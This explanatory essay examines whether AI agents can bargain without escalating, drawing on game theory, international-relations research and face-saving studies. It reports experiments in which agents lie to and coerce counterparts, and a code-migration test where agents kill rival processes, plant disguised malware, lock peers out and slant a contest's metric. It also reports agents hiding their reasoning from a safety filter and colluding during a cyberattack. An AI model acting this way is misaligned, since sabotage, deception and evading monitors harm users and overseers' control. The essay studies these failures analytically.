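# Can AI agents bargain without escalating when they cannot verify each other?

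## Bargaining, threats and what verification would do

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its *principal*. Agents with different principals sometimes have to settle conflicting aims, and they already do so when trading real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. They closed 186 deals, and no human stepped in until the employees met to exchange the items. Anthropic says this market was not especially adversarial. Bargaining gets harder when the agents' principals have conflicting aims and neither agent can check what the other tells it.

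Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, staged an office dispute of this kind. Two AI assistants have to book a one-hour meeting for their principals, two team leads of equal rank. Agent A's principal asks for 11:00, when B's principal has to prepare for a supplier audit. B's principal asks for 13:00, when A's principal has to decide on a campaign launch. Both are free only at 09:00. Each assistant sees only its own principal's calendar. Each puts a hold on a slot and can see the other's hold, and the system books the meeting as soon as the holds match.

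Across 50 such pairs of calendars and nearly 2,000 runs, assistants instructed to represent their principals accurately always arranged a meeting, and about 97% of runs ended on a compromise that A's principal found acceptable. The researchers then changed only A's instructions. A ended up with no meeting in 35% of runs when told to press for the preferred slot by persuasion, 13% when allowed to lie, and 45% when told to use pressure. The last figure is an upper bound, because a configuration error cut those runs off after 8 messages instead of 12.

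A pressured B with two tools that only A had. One showed a permanent review of B's principal to that person's managers. The other reported B for misconduct, which could get it suspended. On a scale where the preferred slot scores 1, an acceptable one 0.5, and a costly slot or no meeting 0, A averaged 0.54 with these tools and 0.51 when it negotiated fairly. Longer runs might have raised the 0.54, but in these runs A won its slot more often and lost the meeting nearly as often.

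### The terms

*Bargaining* is any attempt by parties with partly conflicting aims to settle who gets what, through words or actions. It includes haggling over a price, as well as placing a hold on an 11:00 time slot and leaving it there. This broad usage goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* applies it to AI systems, with examples ranging from litigation to dividing up computing power.

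A party's *outside option* is what it gets or does if there is no agreement. In Project Deal, a seller would have kept the snowboard, and the two assistants would have had no meeting. A party has no reason to accept a deal worth less to it than its outside option, so much of bargaining is trying to make one's own outside option look better or the other side's look worse.

A *threat* is a statement that a penalty will follow if the other side refuses. *Coercion* means changing another party's choice by threatening or imposing such penalties. Smith and colleagues distinguish it from persuasion and deception by its effect on the target's reasoning. Persuasion supplies arguments or framings that the target accepts and that lead it to prefer the requested action, such as "Your principal could do the audit prep in the afternoon". Deception supplies false premises, such as "My principal is out of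 the building except at 11:00" when that is untrue. Coercion makes refusal worse for the target without changing its view of the facts, as in "Agree, or I file the review". Real exchanges mix the three. A deal can also fail without coercion. In the persuasion runs, A had no means of punishing B, and a third of the meetings still fell through because A would not give way.

*Escalation* is a sequence of moves in which each side raises the penalties it threatens or imposes on the other. Smith and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean mounting penalties from one side. Of the coercive tactics they scored in the scheduling dispute, this one was associated with the worst results for A, 0.40 below the fair-negotiation baseline. B had no way to retaliate, so two-sided escalation was impossible in that dispute.

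*Face* is the standing a party claims before its counterpart and any audience. A party can lose face by visibly backing down, which gives it a reason to refuse a deal it would otherwise take.

### What there is to verify

*Explicit verification* means checking a counterpart's private facts, checking its code or commitments, or auditing whether it kept a deal. These are separate tasks, and the office dispute shows how much they can differ.

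B cannot check private facts such as the calendar of A's principal, so if A reports that 09:00 is taken, B has only A's word for it. The lying version of A could exploit this, and it got its preferred slot in 70% of runs, compared with 3% when it negotiated fairly. B would detect a lie about the calendar if it could read the calendar itself.

A *credible commitment* is a promise or threat that the other side has good reason to believe will be carried out. For A to coerce B by threatening to file the review, B must believe both that A will file it if B refuses and that A will hold back if B agrees. If B expects the penalty either way, it gains nothing by giving in. To verify a commitment in advance, B would have to inspect A's instructions or code, or see that A has made itself unable to choose otherwise. Human negotiators can rarely inspect each other in this way, but software agents might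 be able to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* raises the possibility of AI systems handing over copies of themselves for inspection.

Compliance is the last thing to be checked, because A and B must first agree on a slot, such as 09:00, before anyone can see whether they stuck to it. In the experiment the booking system does this automatically, because an agent cannot agree to one slot while holding another. But if A had promised "we take your slot next time", nothing in the set-up would have checked whether it kept that promise. An audit also needs to have consequences, because B is no better off if it finds out that A broke a promise and nothing follows.

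### Why fights happen when a deal exists

The standard account of why bargaining breaks down comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that fighting is wasteful. Whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand without fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept them from reaching that agreement. Pointing out that their aims conflicted, or that each expected to gain more than it lost, explains little.

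In his example, two parties bargain over $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, and any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off. More generally, let *p* be A's chance of winning and let *a* and *b* be A's and B's costs of fighting, all measured as shares of the prize. A will accept any share above *p* − *a*, and B will let A have any share below *p* + *b*. The gap between these limits is *a* + *b*, so some deal is better for both than fighting whenever fighting costs anything. This holds as long as neither side enjoys gambling and they can divide the prize finely enough.

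Fearon then finds two convincing reasons why rational parties could still fail to agree on a split within the gap. One is private information combined with a motive to misstate it. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer over the $100 and does not know what a fight would cost B. If the cost is $20, B accepts $30 or more. If it is $5, B expects $45 from fighting and refuses anything less. A can offer $45, keep $55 and be certain of peace. Or A can offer $30, which leaves A with $70 if B's cost is high and a fight worth $30 to A if it is low. If A puts the chance of a high cost at 80%, the low offer brings 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = $62 on average, which beats $55. A therefore makes the low offer, and one time in five there is a fight, even though a 50–50 split would have left both sides better off. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, because a bigger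 offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the party making it.

B cannot inform A by simply announcing its cost, because a B with the $20 cost would also announce $5 to get the better offer. A knows this and learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves the point for a model in which B may make any statement it likes before A moves. If statements carry no penalty, and leaving aside cases where A picks its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says and the risk of a fight does not change. In his historical case, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted three days earlier that St. Petersburg would bluster. A party can convey its resolve by taking a step that a less determined party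 would not dare to take, such as mobilising troops. Steps like that bring their own risk of war, which is one way that bargaining turns into escalation.

The other reason is that promises may not bind, which can lead to a fight even when nobody is hiding anything. Fearon's main case is a power that expects to grow stronger. In a version of the example with three rounds of $100 each, a fight in any round decides that round and all later ones, and A names the terms in each round. The sides are evenly matched today, but from the second round on, A would win 90% of fights. If B fights now, it can expect half of the $300, minus the $20 cost of fighting, or $130. If it waits, A can take everything in rounds two and three, because a fight would then be worth nothing to B (10% of $200, minus $20). The most that A can offer for peace is all of today's $100, which is less than $130, so B fights. Both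 sides know that an even split in every round would have given each of them $150, but B cannot rely on A to stick to that split once A is strong.

Fearon also considers prizes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but finds them a weaker cause of conflict because the parties can usually add a side payment, take turns or draw lots. Meeting slots are hard to divide too, but 09:00 was also an option in the dispute over 11:00 and 13:00.

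The two main causes of conflict require different kinds of verification. If A could check B's cost of fighting, it would offer $45 to a low-cost B and $30 to a high-cost B, and they would not fight. That check would not help in the three-round case, where both sides already know all the facts. It would help there if A could bind itself to the even split and B could see that A had done so. Reading A's code is not enough if A can replace it afterwards. Auditing compliance can substitute for a binding promise if the audit catches a breach while B can still respond or someone else can punish it. But a binding promise about the split would not reveal whether B's cost was $5 or $20, so agents that face both problems need both remedies. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, prove that, under certain conditions, agents able to make conditional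 commitments and conditionally disclose private information can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding demands. In DiGiovanni's example, one agent commits to demanding 50% of a resource and the other commits to demanding 70%. Both commitments are credible, but the demands total more than 100%, so each agent falls back on its outside option, which may be conflict.

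### Why a record is weaker than a check

Much of the restraint between parties that cannot verify each other depends on a visible record of what the other side has done before. Fearon allows that announcements can become informative if the parties meet often enough, in similar enough situations, for reputations to form. But a record shows past behaviour, and the counterpart still has to guess at the private facts and intentions behind the next move.

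That guess may be less reliable for AI agents than for people. In the scheduling experiment, the same language models played A under every set of instructions. They gave up their preferred slot in nearly every run when told to be fair, but in only 1–3% of runs when told to use pressure. An assistant with a long record of always compromising could have started pressuring B overnight because its principal edited a prompt. B could have found this out in advance by checking the prompt, but not by looking at the assistant's record.

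Records also fail when the first betrayal leaves the victim unable to retaliate. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Expecting to be neighbours for a long time doesn't help, because the victim would be dead. An agent that could delete its counterpart, or empty the counterpart's account in one transaction, would be in much the same position.

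A party may also fight to protect its reputation. If it gives way today, it may look like an easy target to everyone who hears about it, so it may choose a fight that the prize alone would not justify. Fearon notes that some accounts explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way, and he applies the same logic to small states that fight losing wars to seem hard to subdue. Verifying private facts would remove much of this motive, because a party would not need to fight to prove toughness that others could inspect.

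### The claim-or-yield game

Different supports for restraint are easier to compare in a single dispute that is simple enough to calculate. One such dispute is the game biologists call hawk–dove, which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973 to study contests between animals. Two parties want the same prize. Each either *claims* it or *yields*, and they fight if both claim. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and the loser of a fight loses 10. If both claim, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so each can expect (4 − 10)/2 = −3. If only one claims, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both yield, they share the prize.

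| | B claims | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims** | −3 each | A gets 4, B gets 0 |
| **A yields** | A gets 0, B gets 4 | 2 each |

The meeting dispute roughly matches this game, with "claim" meaning holding out and "yield" meaning moving to 09:00. But Smith and colleagues score both surrender and a failed meeting at zero, whereas in the game a fight is worse than surrender.

Sharing gives the best equal result, but it is unstable because a party that is sure the other will yield can claim and get 4 instead of 2. If it is sure the other will claim, it does better to yield and get 0 instead of −3. Each party therefore wants to do the opposite of what the other does, but if they are alike and choose at the same time, neither knows whether to claim or yield.

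Suppose then that each party claims with some probability *q*. Against such a counterpart:

- claiming brings −3*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 7*q* on average;
- yielding brings 0 × *q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 2*q*.

Both parties would claim more often if claiming had the higher payoff, and less often if yielding did. They settle where the two payoffs are equal: 4 − 7*q* = 2 − 2*q*, which gives *q* = 0.4. This is the symmetric equilibrium, the only point where both parties follow the same rule and neither gains by changing its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the general formula as the value of the prize divided by the cost of the fight, which here is 4/10.

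If each side independently claims 40% of the time, both claim in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of encounters, exactly one claims in 48%, and both yield in 36%. Each party's average payoff is 2 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2, compared with 2 if they always shared. Fights account for the entire shortfall of 0.8, because each fight destroys 10, or 5 per party, and 16% of 5 is 0.8. In every other outcome the parties divide the full 4, which averages 2 each.

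The game has two further equilibria, in which one party always claims and the other always yields. (The encyclopedia's statement that there are none in pure strategies, meaning without randomising, is true only if both parties must use the same strategy.) The parties never fight in these equilibria, but they need some way of knowing which of them claims and which yields, and the one that yields gets nothing.

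Any mechanism that might stand in for verification should therefore be judged by whether it brings the rate of fights below 16%, for which kinds of agents, and what those agents must be able to observe. Reaching 16% requires only knowledge of the payoffs, not observation of the counterpart. The kind of agent matters a great deal even among current language models. In the scheduling dispute, 83% of runs under pressure with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as B ended without a meeting. The other two models tested as B gave A its preferred slot in 73–79% of runs and had far fewer failed meetings. Those two had a lower rate of fights because they surrendered, so the comparison should also include the payoffs to each side.

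## How a dispute between AI agents escalates

In the scheduling dispute, only A could punish the other side. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which every agent could do damage, though nobody had told them to.

The company's researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to migrate the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) to a different language. One copy might be told to use Rust, another Go and another TypeScript. The backend sat on a fourth machine that all three could reach, and at first none of them knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes per model. They based the experiment on behaviour that Anthropic had already seen in real use.

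### From a missing program to a lockout

The agent told to use Rust might install its new backend and later find something else running in its place. A bug, an automatic restore, or a colleague with different instructions could explain this, but every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing its work.

To defend its work, the agent then writes a script that repeatedly finds competing processes and shuts them down. The Go agent sees only that its program dies every time it starts, which looks more hostile than the original replacement did, so it responds with a script of its own. Both scripts run in a loop, so the fight now continues without further decisions from anyone.

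Agents also disguised their programs to get past each other's scripts, and some planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. Anthropic describes the sabotage as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. Disguise makes the original misreading harder to correct. If the Go agent finds hostile code with the TypeScript agent's name on it, the Go agent may retaliate against the TypeScript agent even though the TypeScript agent did nothing.

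The last step is to lock the others out by disabling their accounts or removing their administrator rights. One agent running on Claude Mythos Preview considered this, weighing the possible harm to real colleagues against an endless fight that would leave the live system unusable. In terms of the claim-or-yield game, it had recognised that everyone claiming is the worst outcome, but the remedy it was considering would take away the others' ability to claim. The basic game has no such move. Adding one gives each agent, like Fearon's gunslingers, a reason to strike early, because an agent that waits may never get a turn.

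### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four kinds by outcome. A run ended by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one agent refused to take any further part, and by truce if all the agents agreed to a resolution. The fourth kind was runs that never settled.

In *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post from Hyrax, which sells code-checking software, 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and described it as its most capable model yet. Of the 120 runs with each of two older models, 61% ended by force with Sonnet 4.6 and 60% with Opus 4.6, and dozens more were never resolved. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

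The 98% measures how the disputes ended, not how peaceful they were. Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, the lockout was then reversed, and a truce followed. Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out tasks and willingness to coordinate are separate traits, and that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. Hyrax goes further, claiming that the more capable models did not fight less. That seems too strong, since a fight that stops within two hours is shorter than one still going after four.

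An agent that has locked the others out can offer to restore access on terms that suit its own task, and the others can no longer keep fighting. If they agree to a truce, it may be more because of the lockout than any goodwill that followed.

### What the agents did to stop

The agents that broke out of the loop had concluded that the others were acting on conflicting orders rather than out of hostility. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. In many of these runs they also wrote apologies, in text files or in the notes attached to code changes. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly by running a hidden program.

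An apology takes little effort to write, and an agent planning another attack could write one too. An agent that removes its code gives up an advantage, and the others could see whether the scripts were gone because they shared the machine. That was a simple check of compliance, so these truces did not happen wholly without verification. But the agents could not check whether a rival would start again. Calling in a human gets around that, provided the human can find out what all three orders were and has the authority to choose between them.

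Anthropic compared models but did not test the peacemaking steps separately, so its results can't show whether the apologies mattered or whether the clean-up alone would have been enough. Anthropic guesses that success depends partly on whether a model considers how the others see the situation and how they will react. It blames the worst escalation on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 failing to do this. It also wants models to have the judgement to stop and defer to a human when a situation is ambiguous.

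### Whose interests the truce served

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead proposed and ran a performance contest between the versions in each language, and the winner took over the codebase. The agents told to use Go or TypeScript lost, conceded gracefully, and gave up on what their users had asked for.

The contest appealed to agents that distrusted each other because they could all check a measured result. But someone had to choose what to measure. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and one reasoning trace contained a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other agents could not verify its reasons for proposing a test.

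The others might accept anyway, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a user values a working backend in the requested language at 1, one in another language at 0, and an unusable server at −1. If the agents never stop fighting, each user gets −1. Drawing lots is worth 1/3 to each user. If Rust wins the contest 90% of the time and the other two languages win 5% each, the contest is worth only 0.05 to the user who wanted Go. That is still far better than −1, so an agent that compares the contest only with fighting should agree to it. But if asking a human would give each language an equal chance, agreeing to the contest lowers that user's expected value from 1/3 to 0.05.

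Whether the users lost out depends on who they were. Three colleagues at one firm might be glad to have any fast, working server. But a developer may ask for Go because the team knows Go, which a speed test does not measure. Three separate clients would have even less reason to accept the result. The agents settled a question that none of their users had authorised them to settle. Anthropic presents the contest as an example of a trade-off between the benefits of autonomy and human oversight.

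### The spiral model

The political scientist Robert Jervis described a similar process between states in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In what he called the spiral model, a state that only wants to be safe builds up its forces. Its neighbour feels less safe and does the same. The first state knows that its own weapons are for defence and assumes that the neighbour knows this too, so it takes the neighbour's build-up as evidence of aggression, and each further round seems to confirm the fear. Jervis also argued that people tend to see others' behaviour as more planned than it is and to overestimate how much it is aimed at them.

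He contrasted this with the deterrence model, in which one side really is an aggressor and presses on when the other looks weak. Firmness stops an aggressor but makes a spiral worse, and the reassurance that can end a spiral encourages an aggressor. A party to the dispute may not be able to tell which situation it is in.

Much of this fits the turf war, in which the agents took interference for malice and answered it with measures that looked malicious to others. Jervis added in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the danger is greatest when defensive measures look just like offensive ones and attack has the advantage. Both conditions held on the shared machine. A script that shuts down rival processes protects one agent's work by destroying another's, and an early lockout could decide the dispute.

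The spiral model explains how the agents fought better than it explains why they had something to fight over. In a pure spiral, both sides could have what they want if they understood each other. Here their aims conflicted, because the backend could not be moved entirely to both Rust and Go. The agents correctly believed that others were undoing their work but misunderstood why. Correcting that mistake could end the sabotage, but somebody still had to choose a language, so the truces needed a human, a contest or an agent willing to stand down.

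The reversed lockouts are also hard to interpret. A truce that followed an apology would support Jervis's case for reassurance if all the agents could still fight. If one agent had already won, firmness might explain the truce equally well.

### Outside the experiment

A real incident comes closer to a pure spiral. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes agents assigned to solve maths problems. A fault sometimes started them in the same directory, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Their tasks didn't conflict, but many of them killed the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being killed themselves, using disguised names, decoy processes and background scripts. Anthropic found no other such case when monitoring its internal traffic.

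Some of those agents blamed a safety filter rather than a rival. They decided that the filter was reacting to keywords in their reasoning, and switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary" to try to hide their reasoning from it. So an agent that misdiagnoses unexplained interference can respond with evasion even if it doesn't believe that anyone is hostile.

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest test is in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which gave pairs of coding agents requests that clash in the same piece of code. Unlike the three migrations, each pair of requests has a solution that satisfies both. A single agent running on Opus 4.8 with both requests found such a solution in 62% of the clashing tasks. Two agents working at the same time, each unaware of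 the other, did so in 16%. Telling them that a peer existed raised this to 26%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The figure was 56% when each agent also had a message channel, the other's request word for word and an instruction to solve both. Knowing the other agent's request may therefore matter more than knowing that the other agent exists, although the instruction to solve both also changed what each agent was trying to do.

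Mediratta and colleagues also had agents take turns on one copy of the code. When agents could see who had edited what, they overwrote the other's work in 30% of handoffs, compared with 15% when they could not. The transcripts suggest that agents who saw this history often mistook a peer's edits for failed attempts at their own task and replaced them. Without it, they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. Mistaking a peer's edits for errors is milder than assuming malice, as the Claude agents did in the turf war, but it still destroys the peer's work.

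Six set-ups using open-weight models from other developers showed a similar gap, with average success falling from 60% for one agent to 19% for two unaware agents, so poor coordination is not limited to Claude. This test could not easily show whether other models would escalate to sabotage, because agents working at the same time had separate copies of the code and most failures were merge conflicts.

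The turf-war results come from one task in a test environment, where the agents had enough access to lock each other out. All three agents in a run were copies of one model, and copies tend to act alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. This similarity could make a truce easier, because an agent inclined to apologise is dealing with others inclined to accept. The results don't show what would happen if Mythos 5 met Opus 4.6, which might use the pause to lock it out. According to the Anthropic system card, Mythos 5 is also somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it may be in a test. Steering the model to suspect this less did not change its behaviour dramatically in Anthropic's other evaluations, but a model that suspects a test may still make peace more readily than it would in real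 use.

In most recent real-world incidents, the problem was that agents cooperated when they should not have, rather than that they escalated a dispute. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews three prominent cases, all of this kind. During a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI agents shared methods through a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. Anderson warns that agents that readily drop their own task for a group's are easier to draw into collusion. The same worry applies to the agents that gave up their users' orders after losing a contest. Training agents to resist others also has risks. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, the model began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business competition.

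## Yielding without losing face

The agents that ended the turf war peacefully first deleted their own hostile code, while a rival might still have been running some. A party that backs down in front of others can lose face as well as what it was competing for. A *face-saving move* lets a party yield or withdraw without appearing to submit. It requires no access to the other side's calendar, code or intentions, so agents that cannot verify each other could use it straight away.

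### What face is

The standard account of face comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman's *Interaction Ritual* (1967). On this account, anyone who deals with other people takes a *line*, a pattern of words and acts that expresses a view of the situation and of everyone in it. Face is the positive social value a person claims through the line others think they are taking. Goffman calls it a loan from society because it depends on how those others read events. A team lead who announces that only 11:00 will do has taken a line. Accepting 09:00 an hour after saying so would contradict it, even if 09:00 suits her well.

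According to Goffman, a person fears losing face partly because others may conclude that they need not show that person consideration in future. The fear should therefore be weaker between parties who will never meet again, and Goffman notes that someone in that position is free to suffer humiliations. He also says people can give face to each other, by arranging for someone to take a better line than that person could have managed alone. So a party that wants its counterpart to back down can offer it face as well as a share of the prize.

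Negotiators often stake their reputation on a demand, because a demand is easier to believe when dropping it would damage their reputation. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling advises that when such an opponent is willing to concede something, the other side should help them argue that the concession fits their earlier position. The winner has to give up part of the victory to do this. A negotiator who boasts about the concession makes it harder for the opponent to grant, and may not get it at all.

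### The price of backing down

The claim-or-yield game gives a rough idea of how much face can matter. In the basic game, a party that yields to a claim gets 0. Now charge that party *f* for the loss of face, so that it gets −*f*. If both yield, neither has submitted to the other and neither pays. The prize is still worth 4, and a fight still costs each side 3 on average. Against a counterpart that claims with probability *q*:

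- claiming brings 4 − 7*q*, as before;
- yielding brings −*fq* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − (2 + *f*)*q*.

The two are equal when *q* = 2/(5 − *f*). A fight needs two claims, so fights happen in *q*² of encounters.

| Cost of losing face (*f*) | Chance of claiming | Encounters that end in a fight | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 44% | −0.67 |
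| 3 | 100% | 100% | −3 |

Most of the loss comes from the extra fights. At *f* = 1, each party's average payoff falls by 0.7. Losing face in a quarter of encounters accounts for 0.25 of that, and fighting in 25% of encounters instead of 16% accounts for the other 0.45. At *f* = 3, submitting is as bad as a fight, so neither party gains by yielding to a claim and both always claim.

A face-saving move lowers *f*. If two parties at *f* = 2 find a way to step back that loses them only 1, fights drop from 44% to 25%. Even a perfect face-saving move only lowers *f* to 0 and fights to 16%, the same rate as for two agents with no face to lose. To get below that, a party would have to gain something by giving way, such as credit for being reasonable. If the credit is worth 1, then *f* is −1, each party claims a third of the time, and 11% of encounters end in a fight. Thanking a counterpart in front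 of its principal might be an easy way to give it such credit.

### Experiments with people

In 1968 the psychologist Bert Brown tested whether people will give up gains to restore lost face. Johnson summarises the experiment in *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* (1971). An accomplice following a fixed program systematically exploited the participants in a bargaining game. An audience then told some participants that they had looked foolish and weak, and told others that they had looked good. The humiliated participants were more likely to retaliate and did so more severely, even though retaliating meant giving up gains. Exploitation alone can't explain this difference, because the accomplice had exploited both groups in the same way.

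Johnson's own experiment was about threats. Twenty male undergraduates each led a "nation" in a race across a map, for points that he converted into money. The first to reach the best goal earned 3,000 points. A second goal was worth 1,000, and a third, which the opponent could not reach, was worth 300. The opponent, Johnson's accomplice, could fine the player. After the player's first move towards the best goal, the opponent sent a note threatening a 3,000-point fine for going there. A player who believed the note could collect 1,000 points from the second goal without a contest, or continue to the best goal and end up with nothing.

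For half of the players, a man called out every move and plotted it on a large wall map. For the other half, a woman whom Johnson describes as attractive did this. She was chosen because earlier work suggested that male students would care more about how they looked in front of her. Of the ten players watched by the man, nine complied at once and one complied later. Of the ten watched by the woman, two complied at once, four complied later and four never did. The second group also rated avoiding the fine as less important and the opponent as less greedy. Johnson concluded that they felt personally attacked and no longer saw the game as a contest over money.

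The groups were tiny, and the woman's presence may have changed more than the players' concern for face, perhaps also making them more willing to gamble that the threat was a bluff. Still, the difference was large and matches the game's prediction for a higher *f* with the same prize and penalty. Johnson advises delivering threats in private, because announcing a threat publicly can make it more credible but also makes yielding more embarrassing for the target.

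Talking does not necessarily help bargainers agree. In the bargaining game that the psychologist Morton Deutsch discusses in *The Face of Bargaining* (1961), players had the most trouble agreeing when both could threaten, and somewhat less when only one could. They maximised their payoffs only when neither could. Letting them communicate made no difference, and requiring them to communicate helped only when just one side could threaten. Deutsch explains the results partly by the players' need to maintain face.

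A third party may make it easier to concede without losing face. In *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation* (Pruitt and Johnson, 1970), 96 undergraduates negotiated, and a mediator suggested settling halfway between the two positions. The suggestion produced substantial concessions. It also relieved the sense of personal weakness that otherwise comes with conceding, especially among negotiators who were torn about doing so. A likely reason is that a negotiator can present the concession as accepting the mediator's idea instead of the opponent's demand. Time pressure also produced concessions, as did an opponent who had moved quickly towards agreement.

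Expecting a third party to intervene can have the opposite effect. Johnson and Tullar (1972), in *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*, compared a non-binding suggestion, a binding decision, a choice between the bargainers' own proposals, and no intervention. Bargainers with a strong need to save face were more conciliatory when they expected no intervention. Perhaps those who expected intervention held out so that someone else would take responsibility for the concession.

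A booking system could mediate between two AI assistants, but it would have to know more than their opening positions. In the office dispute, splitting the difference between 11:00 and 13:00 would give noon, when A's principal has an incident review and B's principal has the final round of a contract negotiation. A system that could read both calendars would suggest 09:00 instead. The assistants could then agree without losing face, but only because a third party had seen the private facts that neither assistant could check.

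### Demands that either side can drop

The wording of a demand also affects how humiliating it is to accept. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed Goffman's idea in *Politeness* (1987). They observed that requests and criticisms threaten the listener's face, and sorted the ways of making them into four strategies, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, later tried out on language models. In the office dispute, A could ask B to give up 13:00 in any of these ways:

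- *Bald on record* (no softening): "Move your hold to 09:00."
- *Positive politeness* (stressing common ground): "We both want this meeting to happen, so let's go for 09:00."
- *Negative politeness* (playing down the imposition): "I'm sorry to ask, but could you possibly move to 09:00?"
- *Off record* (only hinting): "09:00 happens to be free on our side."

In Brown and Levinson's theory, the choice depends on who has more power, how close the two parties are, and how much the speaker is asking for. The hint is the easiest for B to accept, because B can propose 09:00 as its own idea. If B ignores the hint, A has not visibly lost anything either.

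*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) explains the appeal of hints with a model of bribery. The police stop a driver for running a red light. The driver can keep quiet, openly offer a bribe, or hint at one by asking whether the matter can be settled on the spot. To put illustrative numbers on the model, suppose a ticket costs $200, a bribe $50 and an arrest for bribery $2,000, and 80% of officers are honest.

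Keeping quiet costs $200, the price of the ticket. Openly offering a $50 bribe costs an average of 0.8 × $2,000 + 0.2 × $50 = $1,610, given an 80% chance that the officer is honest. Hinting at the bribe costs an average of 0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $50 = $170, because a corrupt officer accepts it and an honest one, who could not prove anything in court, just writes the ticket.

This works only if corrupt officers act on vaguer remarks than honest ones do. Pinker and colleagues show that if both kinds were equally likely to act on any given remark, the driver should either make an open offer or keep quiet, depending on how many officers are honest. With the numbers above, an open offer would be better than keeping quiet only if fewer than about 8% were honest. Pinker and colleagues argue that the two kinds do differ in practice, because some innocent drivers make the same remarks and an officer who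 makes a false arrest can get into trouble.

Pinker and colleagues extend the argument to cases where the only penalty is social, such as slipping a head waiter some money for a table. A bargainer who hints at a demand is in much the same position, risking loss of face rather than arrest. If the other side declines, neither party has openly made a claim or submitted. They also suggest why people hint even when everyone can guess what they mean. An explicit request creates *common knowledge*: each party knows what the speaker wants, knows that the other knows it, and so on. After a hint, both can carry on as if nobody had asked.

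The same deniability protects people who make threats. In one of the paper's examples, a gangster admires a shop and says it would be a shame if something happened to it. An agent that threatens this way is harder to punish than one that announces a penalty.

Hints may also be less useful between software agents than between people. The listener may miss the message. When Li and colleagues had a language model turn direct statements into hints, two human raters agreed that the meaning had survived in only 1 of 13 cases. In one example, a claim that a certain player looked guilty became a remark that everyone else could decide what the pattern usually meant. If the agents keep a full log, anyone who reads it later also has time to work out what a hint was for.

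### The audience

Political scientists call the punishment a leader faces for backing down in front of onlookers an *audience cost*. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between two governments, each of which can attack, back down or wait. The longer a government waits before backing down, the more its public punishes it. If the crisis lasts long enough, the punishment becomes so severe that neither government will back down, and they go to war. But the prospect of punishment also lets a government show that it is serious, because a leader who expects to be punished for an empty threat has a reason not to make one.

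This gives parties a motive to raise *f* on purpose. Suppose A publicly vows never to back down, which raises its own *f* above 3 while B's stays at 0. Claiming is now better for A whatever B does, so B's best reply is to yield, and A takes the whole prize without a fight. If both vow at once, they always fight. An agent may therefore refuse a way to yield without losing face because it wants the other side to believe it has none.

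Michael Tomz measured audience costs in a survey experiment in 2007. Some of his American respondents read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others about one who threatened to send troops and then did not. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. In a similar experiment in 2012, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the public punished a president less for backing down if he said that new information had changed his mind. A bargaining agent could easily save face in the same way.

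It is less clear how much audience costs matter in real crises. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to commit themselves, and that the public cares more about the policy than about whether it matches the leader's words. If they are right, leaders mostly keep *f* low by staying vague.

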